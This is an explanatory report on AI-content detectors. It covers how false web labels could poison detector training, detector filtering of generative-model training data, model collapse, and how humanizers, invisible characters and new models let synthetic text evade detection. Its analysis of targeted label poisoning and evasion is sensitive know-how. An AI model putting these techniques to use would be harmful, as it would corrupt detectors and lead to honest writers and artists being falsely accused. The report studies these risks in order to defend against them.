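The only direct comparison on a detector used correct labels, so it was not a test of wrong labels. Wu and colleagues applied Co-teaching and SAM, a training method that looks for parameters whose loss stays low after small changes, to a detector of ChatGPT text. Both made the detector worse in most cases. Wu and colleagues say this is because the methods look for false labels, whereas the problem with text is that many correct labels are too coarse. The result is a reason for detector makers whose labels are mostly right not to use such methods as a precaution.

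Their own training method, which they tested with 10% of the labels flipped, joins several texts with the same label, three by default. It trains a small helper network to judge the joined text while the detector learns to judge the single texts. Even with the flipped labels, the method improved the detectors, which generally lost less accuracy than they did without it.

Joining texts probably helps partly by averaging out wrong labels. If 10% of the texts labeled "synthetic" are really human-written, two or more of a random three will be human-written only 2.8% of the time. Averaging would do little against errors concentrated in one kind of text, because two or three mislabeled texts of that kind could easily be joined.

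Another option is to train without web labels. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data from Unknown Sources via Dual-Path Guidance* (2025) trains a detector of fake faces on an older labeled collection and unlabeled pictures from social networks. A false hashtag has no effect on the detector because training never uses it. An outsider can still influence which pictures are used. The detector must also classify those pictures itself, so it may repeat mistakes it learned from the older collection.

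## What happens when a corrupted detector filters training data for other models?

Some developers of generative models run detectors over scraped text and images to keep synthetic items out of their training data. If the detector learned from wrong labels, its mistakes affect which items the new model trains on. These mistakes are harder to notice than false accusations in a classroom, because a student can contest an accusation but a blogger never finds out that a filter dropped a post.

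### Who filters, and with what

The clearest evidence comes from makers of image and video generators. The Chinese delivery company Meituan writes in its *LongCat-Image Technical Report* (2025) that even a small share of AI-generated pictures gave its model's output a "plastic" or "greasy" texture. The model learned faster at first but couldn't reach the same realism later in training. Meituan therefore built its own detector and removed all the AI-generated pictures it found from the data for the early training stages. Tencent used a stricter rule, according to its *HunyuanImage 3.0 Technical Report* (2025). It ran a detector and also dropped every image from any source where a high proportion was AI-generated. Tencent kept less than 45% of its original 10 billion-plus images after all its filters, most of which check for other things.

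*Wan* (2025), a paper on the video generator of the same name, reports that generated images made the model significantly worse even when they were less than 10% of the training data, so the team trained a classifier to remove them. *Z-Image* (2025) also describes a dedicated classifier and cites findings from Google's Imagen 3 as the reason.

Meituan and Tencent don't list provenance metadata or invisible watermarks among their filters. Both remove pictures with visible watermarks, which would incidentally catch some synthetic images. Wan's developers instead crop out watermarks and logos, so the classifier would have to catch a cropped Sora clip. Neither Meituan nor Tencent says where its detector's labels came from, so outsiders can't judge whether false hashtags could reach the detector. Tencent says only that it balanced the training data by sampling from different groups.

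There is much less public evidence for text. In *DACTYL*, Thorat and Caines (2025) write that language-model developers "may have to start" filtering out AI text, which suggests that the researchers didn't know of a standard practice. Pangram offers its detector for this purpose in *AI detector for ML engineers & data scientists*, with sample code that keeps a document if less than 30% of it is AI-generated. The customers named on the page are mostly education and media services, so the page shows that the product exists, but not that any large developer uses it.

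The filters for FineWeb, a well-known public collection of web text for training language models, don't check whether a person or a machine wrote a page. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) traces a page of nonsense in FineWeb to Nepenthes, a tool that traps crawlers in a maze of generated pages. Nepenthes strings words together using simple statistics, and one sentence it produced mentions the Red Sox, the Dutch and the population of Las Vegas. FineWeb's language filter classified the page as English with 98.5% confidence. When the researchers rebuilt FineWeb's filtering steps, 3.0% of the maze pages passed. Modern chatbots write far more readable pages, so filters that look only at surface quality would be unlikely to stop those pages.

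### A million documents

Suppose a developer scrapes a million documents, 200,000 of them synthetic, and filters them with a detector that flags 95% of synthetic documents and 1% of human-written ones. Now suppose poisoning changes these rates to 80% and 5%.

| | Before poisoning | After poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic documents kept | 10,000 | 40,000 |
| Real documents kept | 792,000 | 760,000 |
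| Synthetic share of what is kept | 1.2% | 5.0% |
| Real documents discarded | 8,000 | 40,000 |
| All documents discarded | 198,000 | 200,000 |

The synthetic share of the kept set is four times as high, and the filter discards five times as many real documents. But the total it discards is almost the same, so a developer who monitors only that total would not notice the problem.

The rise in contamination comes almost entirely from the lower true positive rate. If only that rate had changed, the kept set would be 4.8% synthetic. If only the false positive rate had changed, it would be 1.3% synthetic, but the developer would still lose 40,000 real documents.

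A starting share of 20% is realistic. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* estimates that 24% of crawlable web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, after correcting for detector errors. The share ranged from 11.6% on the most widely linked sites to 27.5% on the least linked ones, such as small businesses and personal pages. The overall share has been growing by about eight percentage points a year. At that pace it would pass 50% in a little over three years, and the data left by the same two filters would then be 4.8% and 17% synthetic.

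In the example, poisoning lowers the detector's accuracy from 98.2% to 92%. Cao and Gong's face classifier lost about as much accuracy when roughly a third of its training labels were flipped at random. Ordinary labeling errors in web data are rarer than that, so a drop of this size is more likely to come from wrong labels concentrated in a few kinds of content. The filter's new mistakes would then be concentrated in the same kinds.

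### Does 5% synthetic content harm a model?

*Will Large-scale Generative Models Corrupt Future Datasets?* (2022) reported experiments that mixed generated images into training data, and called for watermarks and better detectors to filter such images out. The following year, Scientific American's *AI-Generated Data Can Poison Future AI Models* described work by Ilia Shumailov and colleagues, who trained a series of language models, each on the output of the one before. When they asked the tenth model about historical English architecture, it wrote gibberish about jackrabbits. The researchers call this model collapse. It happens because each model slightly overproduces common patterns and underproduces rare ones, and the next model learns from that output.

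These early experiments mostly used purely synthetic data, which no filter would leave behind. Bohacek and Farid (2023), in *Nepotistically Trained Generative Image Models Collapse*, tested much smaller shares:

1. They took 900 photographs of faces, 30 from each of 30 demographic groups, and had Stable Diffusion 2.1 make a matching synthetic face for each.
2. They retrained the model on 900 faces, of which 100%, 50%, 25%, 10%, 3.3% or none were synthetic.
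3. They used the retrained model to make new faces, put these in place of the old synthetic ones, and retrained again, for five rounds in all.

The model didn't get worse when trained on only real faces. When any of the faces were synthetic, even 30 out of 900 (3.3%), it improved slightly in the first round but produced badly distorted faces by the fifth. Matching the synthetic faces' colors to real ones didn't prevent the collapse, and neither did replacing the malformed faces, though Bohacek and Farid tried these remedies only on the fully synthetic set. When 25% of the faces were synthetic, the damage also spread to prompts unrelated to the training faces, such as a marine biologist diving in a field of sunflowers.

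Five more rounds of training on real faces repaired only part of the damage. The standard measure of realism returned to its original level, but some faces were still distorted. Bohacek and Farid write that the match between pictures and captions almost recovered, but they report an average score of 27.3, compared with 35.1 for the original model.

The 3.3% figure lies between the 1.2% and 5% in the filter example, but it is the smallest share Bohacek and Farid tested, not a threshold. The setting was also harsh, because the model trained on the same 900 pictures 50 times in each round and had generated all the synthetic ones itself. A scraped collection contains the output of many generators, and Bohacek and Farid leave open whether images from another company's model would have the same effect.

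The main reply to the collapse experiments is that fresh real data prevents it. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, write the training data for each round as a mixture, with a share λ of synthetic data and 1 − λ of human data. A simple calculation shows why the human part matters. Suppose that a rare turn of phrase makes up a share h of human text, and that each model uses it only half as often as its training data does. The share in the next training set is then (1 − λ)h plus λ times half the current share. Repeated many times, it settles at

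h × (1 − λ) / (1 − λ/2)

| Synthetic share of each training set (λ) | How much of the rare phrase survives in the training data |
|---|---|
| 1.2% | 99.4% |
| 5% | 97.4% |
| 20% | 88.9% |
| 50% | 66.7% |
| 100% | 0% |

The loss stays bounded unless the data is entirely synthetic, and raising the synthetic share from 1.2% to 5% loses about two percent of the rare material. This toy model can't explain the collapse Bohacek and Farid observed at 3.3%, so something besides the slow loss of rare patterns must have contributed. The model also assumes that fresh human data arrives in every round. Xie and Hu report both that a small synthetic share can cause collapse and that a mixture is safe below some limit, which depends on the task.

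For text, Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025), in *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*, ran the experiment closest to a data filter. They fine-tuned two small language models, GPT-2 and SmolLM2, on Wikipedia articles and had them write continuations. In each of nine more rounds, they fine-tuned the original models again on a mixture of articles and continuations, of which between half and two thirds was synthetic. They compared training on the whole mixture with softer filtering, in which a detector's score for each text determined how often it was sampled for training.

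Training on the unfiltered mix of human and synthetic text made the models worse. Filtering with the detector prevented this, although the detector had correctly classified only 86% of texts from unfamiliar sources in a separate test. In 11 of 12 settings, the filtered models' perplexity on real articles (a measure of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better) was between 1.5% and 7.4% lower than that of the unfiltered models. In the twelfth, it was 26% lower. When half the pool was synthetic, the filtered models also did better than models trained only on the human texts. Drayson and colleagues conclude that well-chosen synthetic text can help, though their filtered models also trained on more examples than the human-only models.

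If training on an unfiltered pool that is at least half synthetic usually makes a language model a few percent worse, a rise in the synthetic share from 1.2% to 5% should do very little harm. However, the two models tested were tiny by current standards, and they were fine-tuned, not trained from scratch. There is more reason to worry about images, because Meituan and Wan's developers saw damage from small synthetic shares in full-scale training. They don't publish the experiments, so it isn't clear whether 5% would do visible harm, or whether 1.2% already would.

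Synthetic documents can also make up a much larger share of one category than of the whole dataset. If the 30,000 additional synthetic documents in the example were all product reviews, and the scrape held 30,000 real reviews, about half of the reviews in the training data would be synthetic, and the 50% row of the table would apply to reviews.

### Whose work gets thrown away

Losing 40,000 of 800,000 real documents at random has about the same effect as scraping slightly fewer pages, so Thorat and Caines expect language-model developers to accept more false positives than a plagiarism checker would. But false positives are rarely random. Suppose that 5% of the real documents, or 40,000, are forum posts by people writing in a second language, and that poisoning causes the detector to flag 80% of them while it still flags 1% of the other real documents. The overall false positive rate is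 then about 5%, as in the example, but the new model is trained on only 8,000 of the 40,000 posts.

Even without poisoning, a detector can wrongly flag much of one group's writing. Ozaman (2026), in *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?*, tested five public detectors, all trained on English, on 1,530 Kazakh passages published before ChatGPT. Four of them flagged 11.8%, 25.5%, 59.3% and 81.4% of the passages. The fifth flagged none, but it also caught no machine-written passages.

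The worst of the five detectors flagged only 52% of machine-written Kazakh but four fifths of human-written Kazakh, so filtering with it would increase the share of machine text. If a fifth of a Kazakh collection were synthetic, that share would rise to about 39%. Part of this could be due to bad data, since Ozaman, a native speaker, judged only 33 of 52 randomly chosen human passages to be sound, and the rest were mostly cut off or broken. But the detector also flagged 28 of the 33 sound passages.

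A filter may also wrongly remove short texts. Ozaman trained a detector on Kazakh, and it flagged 7.6% of full-length human passages but 24.4% of 50-word human excerpts. One reason seems to be that the training data, though correctly labeled, contained machine-written texts that were shorter than the human ones, so the detector learned to treat short length as a sign of machine writing. A filter with this bias would be more likely to remove comments and brief news items than essays. Ozaman also cites two studies that found a bias against non-native writers of English and a similar study on Czech that found none.

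Tencent's rule of dropping whole sources can magnify such errors. Suppose a corrupted detector flags 6,000 of the 10,000 hand-drawn pictures on an illustrators' website. If the limit for a source is 50%, the developer loses all 10,000. Tencent doesn't publish its limit. Conversely, a website full of a new generator's pictures would stay under the limit if the detector missed most of them.

Some of the people whose work the filter removes would be pleased. Revoy, the comic artist, objects to generators having trained on his drawings at all. But the new model's users are worse off, because it knows less about Kazakh or pen-and-ink drawing. Shumailov expects model collapse to affect rare material first, including material from marginalized groups. A filter that wrongly flags unusual work removes some of the same material, so for a small language a bad filter may do more harm than no filter.

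### When the filter's verdicts become labels

A developer could reuse a filtered scrape to train the next detector, with the kept data as human examples and the discarded data as synthetic ones. In the example, 4% of the discarded data (8,000 of 198,000) would actually be human before poisoning, and 20% would be after.

In the noise formula, the old detector's false positive rate becomes a (5%) and its miss rate becomes b (20%). A new detector could cope with that much noise if it were scattered, but the old detector's errors cluster because it treats similar items alike. If it flags nearly every forum post by a second-language writer, the new detector will learn to do the same from thousands of consistent examples.

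Training a new detector on an old one's labels only passes on the old one's mistakes, but those mistakes can grow when a new generator appears. The old detector mislabels some of the new generator's text as human, and the next detector learns to do the same.

Testing on the filtered data wouldn't reveal any of this. The filter kept only documents that scored below the old detector's threshold, so that detector's false positive rate on them would be exactly zero, even though it had just discarded 40,000 real documents. The new detector, having learned the same rule, would look nearly as good. A developer can avoid this problem by testing on old human texts that never went through the filter. None of the four image and video developers describes training a detector on its own filter's output, so this loop is a risk rather than a known practice.

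After removing synthetic images from the training data, Meituan also used a detector as one of several reward models, which score the generator's pictures so that further training can raise the scores. The generator thus learned to make pictures that the detector classifies as real. If wrong labels had taught the detector to classify some kind of synthetic picture as real, this training would push the generator toward that kind. Meituan released the generator to the public, so such pictures could spread on the web, and a later filter built on the same detector would fail to remove them. The stage that seems to have used this reward lasted only about 300 training steps, which limits how far the generator could shift.

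### Models trained on choices that someone has rigged

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (Wei and Zhang, 2025) gives a theoretical analysis of a closely related loop. A company shows users several generated pictures, lets them choose the one they like, and trains the next model on the chosen ones. A rival pays some users to choose badly. The users act as a filter because their choices determine what the next model learns from, though the wrong labels here are false preferences rather than false claims about whether something is real.

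Let u be how strongly honest users favor a kind of picture, v how strongly the paid users favor it, and φ the fraction of paid users. If users choose among many pictures and the company trains only on the chosen ones, each round changes the share of that kind as follows:

new share = old share × [(1 − φ) × u / (average u) + φ × v / (average v)]

Suppose there are two kinds of pictures, A and B, each starting at half of the output. Honest users favor A three to one, and paid users favor B three to one. Without paid users, A's share rises to 75% after one round and keeps rising toward 100%. With 20% paid users, it rises to only 65% in the first round but still approaches 100%. If more than a quarter of users are paid, A's share settles below 100%, at 90% with 30% paid users and 70% with 40%.

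Wei and Zhang's general result is that the model keeps improving by the honest users' standards as long as the two groups' tastes are positively correlated. If the correlation is negative, improvement is no longer guaranteed, though in the example the model still improves when few users are paid.

In each round of Wei and Zhang's experiments, a small image generator made 50,000 pictures of animals and vehicles and trained on the 25,000 that a model of users' preferences scored highest. The simulated users liked airplanes most. When Wei and Zhang flipped 20% of the preference labels at random, the generator still made a fair number of airplanes and cars. When they chose which 20% to flip, it ended up making mostly the three least popular kinds. The pictures didn't look much worse, so a check on image quality would have missed the attack. To choose the flips, an attacker needs a good model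 of what users like. A rival company could learn this from its own customers, but a prankster could not.

A corrupted filter's losses compound mainly when models train on one another's output. If the filter keeps a fifth of all pencil portraits and nearly everything else, the portraits' share of the training data falls to about a fifth of what it was. It stays there in later rounds if people keep posting new portraits. But if each new training set consisted only of the previous model's pictures, filtered the same way, the share would fall to about a fifth again each time, leaving less than 1% of the original share after three rounds.

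Wei and Zhang also tried adding real pictures to the rigged ones. This pulled the output back toward the real mix but not toward what users wanted, so they consider it an inadequate defense. A developer who filters scraped data wants the real mix, so adding real data suits this case better, as long as that data doesn't pass through the corrupted filter. Text and pictures made before AI generators existed would qualify, but Shumailov doubts that there is enough old data for ever larger models, and such data doesn't cover recent events. Rik Sarkar of the University of Edinburgh suggests shared image collections whose curators know that humans made every image.

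## Is mislabeling a bigger problem than the other ways detectors fail?

Mislabeling is probably not a bigger problem than the other failures for most detectors in use today. People can already hide synthetic work with a rewriting tool, and detectors make many errors on unfamiliar material even when all their training labels are correct. Mislabeling matters more for image and video detectors, whose makers take more labels from the web. It can also lead to false accusations against people who had nothing to do with the detector, which evasion rarely does.

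### How well text detectors work

Commercial text detectors have become very accurate on easy cases. In June 2026, Epoch AI tested three of them on 495 passages written before 2022 by 99 well-known writers, and on 594 passages by three leading language models. Half of the machine passages answered a plain request, such as a request for a short story about a lost dog. For the other half, the model had to imitate one of the writers.

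| | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human passages wrongly flagged (of 495) | 0 | 0 | 19 (4%) |
| Plain AI passages missed (of 297) | 0 | 2 (1%) | 1 (0.3%) |
| Imitations missed (of 297) | 30 (10%) | 32 (11%) | 53 (18%) |
| Imitations of scientific writing missed (of 99) | 25 (25%) | 24 (24%) | 29 (29%) |

Sixteen of Originality.ai's 19 false flags were on fiction. The other two detectors had no false flags, but that doesn't establish a false positive rate of one in 10,000, because a detector with a true rate of 0.6% would still make no errors on 495 passages about 5% of the time.

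A much larger test supports the same conclusion. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) compared Pangram 4.1 with several general-purpose chatbots on 36,427 documents from 24 public collections. One of the researchers works for Pangram. The chatbots had no special training as detectors, only a prompt that asked who had written the text. Pangram and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon each caught 97% of the fully AI-written texts. Pangram flagged none of the 9,687 English texts written by people, and Gemini flagged one.

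Detectors do worse when a model rewrites or polishes a person's draft. In a sample of 860 documents, the best chatbot recognized the AI prose in 81% of these texts, compared with 96.5% of texts a model wrote from scratch. But the lightest edits in one collection changed only about 2% of the words, so it is debatable whether "AI" is the right label for those texts.

Jabarian and Imas tested an earlier generation of detectors on 1,992 human passages from before 2020, including reviews, news, résumés and novels, and on matching passages from four language models. At a threshold of 0.5, Pangram flagged none of the human passages and missed between 1.3% and 2.7% of the machine-written ones, depending on the model. Originality.ai flagged 0.1% of the human passages but missed up to 37% of one model's texts. Its errors in Epoch AI's test were nearly the reverse, perhaps because the company had changed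 the product between the two tests. A free detector trained on the output of GPT-2 flagged 95% of the human passages.

### Disguised text and new models

*Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* describes a test in which a language model wrote three new versions of each of 642 published abstracts in chemistry, computer science, political science and theology. The versions ranged from a polished copy to a fresh abstract based on the article. Pangram missed 14% to 19% of these rewrites, depending on when the originals came out, and GPTZero missed 38% to 44%. After the researchers ran the rewrites through a commercial "humanizer", a service that rewrites AI text to get it past detectors, both detectors missed between 96% and 98.5%.

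The researchers didn't check whether the humanized abstracts kept their scientific meaning, so some may have been useless to a cheater. Jabarian and Imas tested another humanizer in 2025 and got a very different result. Pangram still caught nearly all the longer passages, while GPTZero missed about half or more in most genres. Results like these depend on the humanizer and the version of the detector, and they go out of date quickly. A journalist at the news site Indicator got 86% of 588 deliberately difficult AI texts past Pangram, but was fairly impressed with how well it held up overall.

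Neither detector flagged any unedited abstract from 2013 to 2015. Pangram flagged 64% to 80% of the abstracts that a model had only polished, and GPTZero flagged 38% to 49%. Someone who asks a chatbot to improve their own paragraph may therefore be more likely to be flagged than someone who has a chatbot write the whole text and then humanizes it.

Detectors can also fail when nobody is trying to fool them. One cause is distribution shift, a difference between the data a detector was trained on and the data it is used on, which often arises when a new language model comes out. Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) measured how much this harms detectors in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*. They had 23 model versions from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba rewrite 4,000 abstracts from before ChatGPT, and set every detector's threshold to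 flag 1% of human abstracts.

A detector trained on a model version's own rewrites usually caught more than 99% of them. Detectors trained only on the same company's earlier versions caught more than 85% for 18 of 20 versions. The exceptions were GPT-5, at 26.6%, and Meta's Muse-Glimmer, at 3.8%, the two versions whose vocabulary differed most from their predecessors'. A detector can therefore work well through several releases and then miss nearly all of the text from the next one.

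A single detector trained on all 23 versions still missed a third of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites. Running 23 specialized detectors side by side caught almost every rewrite but flagged 12% of human abstracts, because each detector added its own false alarms. Pangram 3.3.2 wrongly flagged only one of 5,000 human abstracts, but it missed between 6.5% of rewrites (GPT-5) and 79.8% (Muse-Glimmer).

Detectors used on a different kind of writing from their training data tend to wrongly flag human text instead. Sandhan and colleagues trained an ordinary text classifier on one large collection, where it reached 95% accuracy and flagged 12% of human texts as AI-written. Its accuracy fell to 77% on academic abstracts, where it flagged 46% of human texts, and to 66% on a third collection that included informal writing from Reddit, where it flagged 26%. The training labels were presumably all correct, yet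 the false positive rate rose far more than in any realistic poisoning scenario described so far.

### Images and sound

Image detectors are much less reliable than text detectors. In *REALIS*, Gushchin, Abud and colleagues (2026) built a collection of 1.43 million real and synthetic images, the latter from 42 generators. They made each synthetic image from a description of a real one, so that detectors couldn't tell them apart by subject matter. For the hardest part, they chose images with content and quality about equally common among real and synthetic images. They then applied up to five successive changes to copies of these images, using changes that pictures undergo online, such as recompression, blurring and color adjustment.

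On these processed copies, the best existing conventional detector had an AUC of 0.550, barely better than guessing (0.5). Retraining on the new collection raised the best result to 0.752. RINE, which had an AUC of 0.97 on an older benchmark, scored 0.443, which is worse than guessing.

This part of the collection is deliberately hard, and one retrained detector reached 0.985 on ordinary, unprocessed test images. But people rarely see unprocessed images online, and even mild processing greatly reduced performance. Much of the drop came from false alarms on real images.

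Fake-speech detectors show similar results. In *Reality Check*, Schäfer and Steinebach (2026) tested five of them on two collections of social media clips. Researchers usually pick the threshold for calling a clip fake after seeing the test scores, which nobody can do in practice. On the harder collection, the F1 score was 52.9% with such a threshold and 50.9% with one chosen in advance. For comparison, flagging every clip as fake gives an F1 of 67% if half the clips are fake. On the other collection, changing the threshold lowered F1 from 91% to as low as 65%.

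### Accidental cues in correctly labeled data

A "shortcut" is an accidental cue that a detector learns, like the name pronunciations in Pangram's Wikipedia articles. The DetectRL benchmark for text detectors contains an extreme example, as well as a set where a third of the "human" records are machine text. Dingfelder and Riess (2025), in *Sure! Here's a short and concise title for your paper*, searched its 56,000 machine-written entries for simple giveaways, such as a refusal to do the task or an opening line that announces the requested abstract. They found possible giveaways in 36% of the machine-written entries overall and in 98.5% of those from Claude.

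Researchers trained a classifier on Claude texts, and it was 99.9% accurate. But when they put an opening line typical of those texts in front of 560 human-written texts, the classifier called 492 of them machine-written. After they removed such giveaways from the training data and retrained it, it misjudged only 16. The original classifier had also learned more than these giveaways, though. In a separate test on other kinds of text, classifiers trained on cleaned and uncleaned data did about equally well.

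Detectors can pick up subtler cues from the prompts used to generate text. *Investigating the Influence of Prompt-Specific Shortcuts in AI Generated Text Detection* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2024) showed that a detector trained on answers to a few prompts partly learns the style those prompts produce. When the model that wrote the answers followed instructions chosen to avoid that style, the detector's AUC on one set of questions and answers fell from 98% to 62%. Training the detector on text from more varied instructions brought its AUC back to nearly 100%.

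With images, the cue is often the file format. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) describes a test collection in which every real image had one set of JPEG compression settings and every synthetic image had another, so a program could have sorted them from the file header alone. A detector that learns such a rule may behave like the two in *BIAS-ID* (2026), whose scores fell as compression rose. Their classifications could therefore depend more on how often someone had saved a picture than on whether it was real.

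File formats can also distort tests of training-free detectors. In *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (2026), one such detector appeared to improve when the researchers compressed the images heavily, because the real images had been JPEGs from the start. About half of the improvement disappeared when they first saved every image the same way. Developers can remove the shortcuts they know about, such as format and subject matter, but *How Noise Benefits AI-generated Image Detection* (2025) warns that detectors may still overfit to unknown ones.

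Training rewards any feature that correlates with a label, whatever the reason. This makes detectors sensitive to groups of similar items with the same wrong label. If nearly all texts with a certain opening line are labeled "synthetic", the detector learns to flag that line. It can likewise learn to flag front-row concert clips if most of them are mislabeled as synthetic. Correctly labeled counterexamples help in both cases.

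However, the opening line harms nobody until someone adds it to a human text, because people don't normally begin an essay that way. A false rule about concerts harms ordinary musicians at once because concerts are common. The classifier also still learned general traces of machine writing from the correctly labeled Claude texts, whereas a false label on a real video teaches a detector the opposite of the truth.

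A shortcut that a detector has already learned can make some false labels nearly harmless, as with the pasted Sora logo. If the detector already treats heavy compression as a sign that an image is synthetic, it will learn little new from real photographs that people post as a joke to a forum that compresses every upload.

### Wrong labels in the test

Errors in test labels can make a detector look worse or better than it is. It looks worse when it is right and the label is wrong. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) measured this effect in ordinary image recognition. Two judges reviewed the labels of 598 pictures from ImageNet-Hard, a collection of difficult images. Accepting their corrections as well as the original answers raised the best model's accuracy from 42.5% to 53.0%. For the five best models, 31% to 37% of the apparent errors were on pictures whose label both judges considered wrong.

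As models improve, label errors tend to make up a larger share of their apparent errors, because the wrong labels remain while the real mistakes disappear. Text detectors are now accurate enough that a few wrong labels can greatly distort their measured error rates. Desai and colleagues left out texts whose human authorship they couldn't trust, such as old web snippets with AI-written summaries added later, and machine-translated spam. Ten such texts among the 9,687 could have made Gemini's false positive rate look about ten times higher. The rule for removing texts needs to be independent of the detector, because a researcher who checks only the texts it flags will remove its apparent false alarms and never find the machine texts it missed.

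A detector looks better than it is when its test data has the same labeling errors as its training data. If 80% of the real concert clips in both sets are falsely labeled "synthetic", a detector that flags all the real concert clips matches 80% of their test labels, while one that correctly passes them all matches 20%. *The Achilles Heel of AI* (2025) describes an experiment in which a model still appeared to perform well with 25% of the labels wrong, as long as the training and validation data had the same errors.

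Some reported differences in detectors' error rates come only from what counts as a mistake. GPTZero can call a text "mixed" and attaches a confidence level to each verdict. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026), GPTZero's false positive rate was very low when only clear "AI" verdicts counted, and about ten times higher when "mixed" and low-confidence verdicts counted too. A school that punishes students for "mixed" essays shouldn't rely on the lower figure.

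### What an attacker would choose

Someone who wants to get one synthetic item past a detector has little reason to poison its training data.

| | Evasion | Poisoning through false web labels |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | One rewrite or edit per item | From dozens to thousands of posts, depending on the target |
| Delay | Minutes | Until the maker next collects data, trains and releases a detector |
| Certainty | The attacker can test the item first | The attacker may never learn whether the posts were used |
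| Who is harmed | People who rely on the verdict about that item | People who make similar real work, or everyone who relies on the detector |

The most important difference may be how sure an attacker can be of the result. Anyone who can query a detector can check its verdict before submitting an essay or posting a picture. A poisoner has to wait for the next release, and even then can't easily tell whether the false labels caused any change in its verdicts. The detector may also change again soon. Pangram retired version 3.3.2 at the end of September 2026, the same month Nakajima and Mizuno tested it. Bad examples could survive such updates if the company kept them in its data, so frequent releases limit the attacker's control more than the possible damage.

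Poisoning is useful to an attacker who wants real work to look fake. Suppose a marketplace for hand-made art runs a detector on its drawings, including 400 pencil portraits by people. If sellers get 100 synthetic drawings past the detector by disguising them, buyers lose money. If false labels have taught the detector to flag a quarter of the portraits, 100 real portraits are flagged and their artists face accusations. Both cases produce 100 errors, but the artists did nothing to cause theirs and can't fix them by changing one file.

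*When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?* (2026), an analysis of European law on labeling synthetic media, notes that a platform that mislabels authentic content can demote or remove it as a result. Suspicion alone can also change how people write. According to The Week's *Pangram* (2026), authors are altering their writing because of that detector's growing use in publishing.

Evasion techniques can also harm honest people, because an edit that hides machine text from one detector can make human text look synthetic to another. Shill and Nandi inserted invisible characters into human-written documents, which left them looking unchanged to readers. A simple detector that flagged 1% of the originals flagged 98% of the altered versions, and Binoculars flagged 62%. Removing the characters before scoring brought the simple detector's rate back to 1%. Someone could use such edits to frame a writer,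 but only one document at a time, and the inserted characters would remain in the file as evidence.

### The case for treating poisoning as minor

Most of the evidence suggests that other failures are more urgent. In some tests, deployed detectors have already missed most of the AI text that came from new models or had been through humanizers. There seems to be no publicly documented case of false web labels corrupting a detector in use. Scattered false labels do little damage until they approach half of the data, and the best-documented commercial text detector doesn't take its labels from the web.

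Chatbots used as detectors further reduce the threat from mislabeled data. They now match Pangram on fully AI-written text without any detector-specific training labels that someone could flip. One of them costs about $27 per 1,000 documents, compared with $376 for Pangram. Chatbots do learn from web text, so many false claims about what AI writing looks like might conceivably affect them, but this is untested.

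Even false accusations have many causes besides poisoning, as shown by some detectors' high false positive rates on fiction, academic abstracts and Kazakh prose. A detector maker who wants to protect honest writers and artists would probably achieve more by collecting many kinds of human-made work than by looking for people who poison the data.

### The case against

This comparison covers how detectors fail now, but fixing one failure can make another possible. To keep up with new generators, a detector's maker needs examples of their output. A company that makes text detectors can often generate its own, though AI companies may restrict how their output is used. Nakajima and Mizuno left Anthropic's Claude models out of their study because of such requirements. Makers of image and video detectors also need examples of the altered copies that circulate on social media, where outsiders can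 influence the labels.

The first weeks after a model's release are the worst time to trust labels from the web. The Veo 3 joke, for example, began soon after the model came out. A developer rushing to update a detector would have been collecting examples when the joke was most popular and few reliably labeled Veo clips were available for comparison. In that sense, distribution shift and mislabeling are partly the same problem.

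Poisoning is also harder to notice than evasion. A detector's maker can buy access to a humanizer and measure how often it fools the detector, as several researchers have done. To find a poisoned group of items, the maker has to guess which kind of real work to test, and backdoors are even harder to find. If an image detector already raises many false alarms on recompressed photographs, a few hundred more on pencil portraits won't stand out.

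Finally, a detector's errors affect more people as more institutions adopt it. Nakajima and Mizuno report that a leading computer science conference screened one track with a commercial detector in 2026 and rejected 178 submissions, 18.4% of the total, without review. If a corrupted detector flagged 5% of the roughly 790 other submissions and the organizers rejected those too, about 40 more submissions would go without review. An author who evades the detector gets one paper through, whereas a corrupted release would cause the same errors at every conference and journal that used it.
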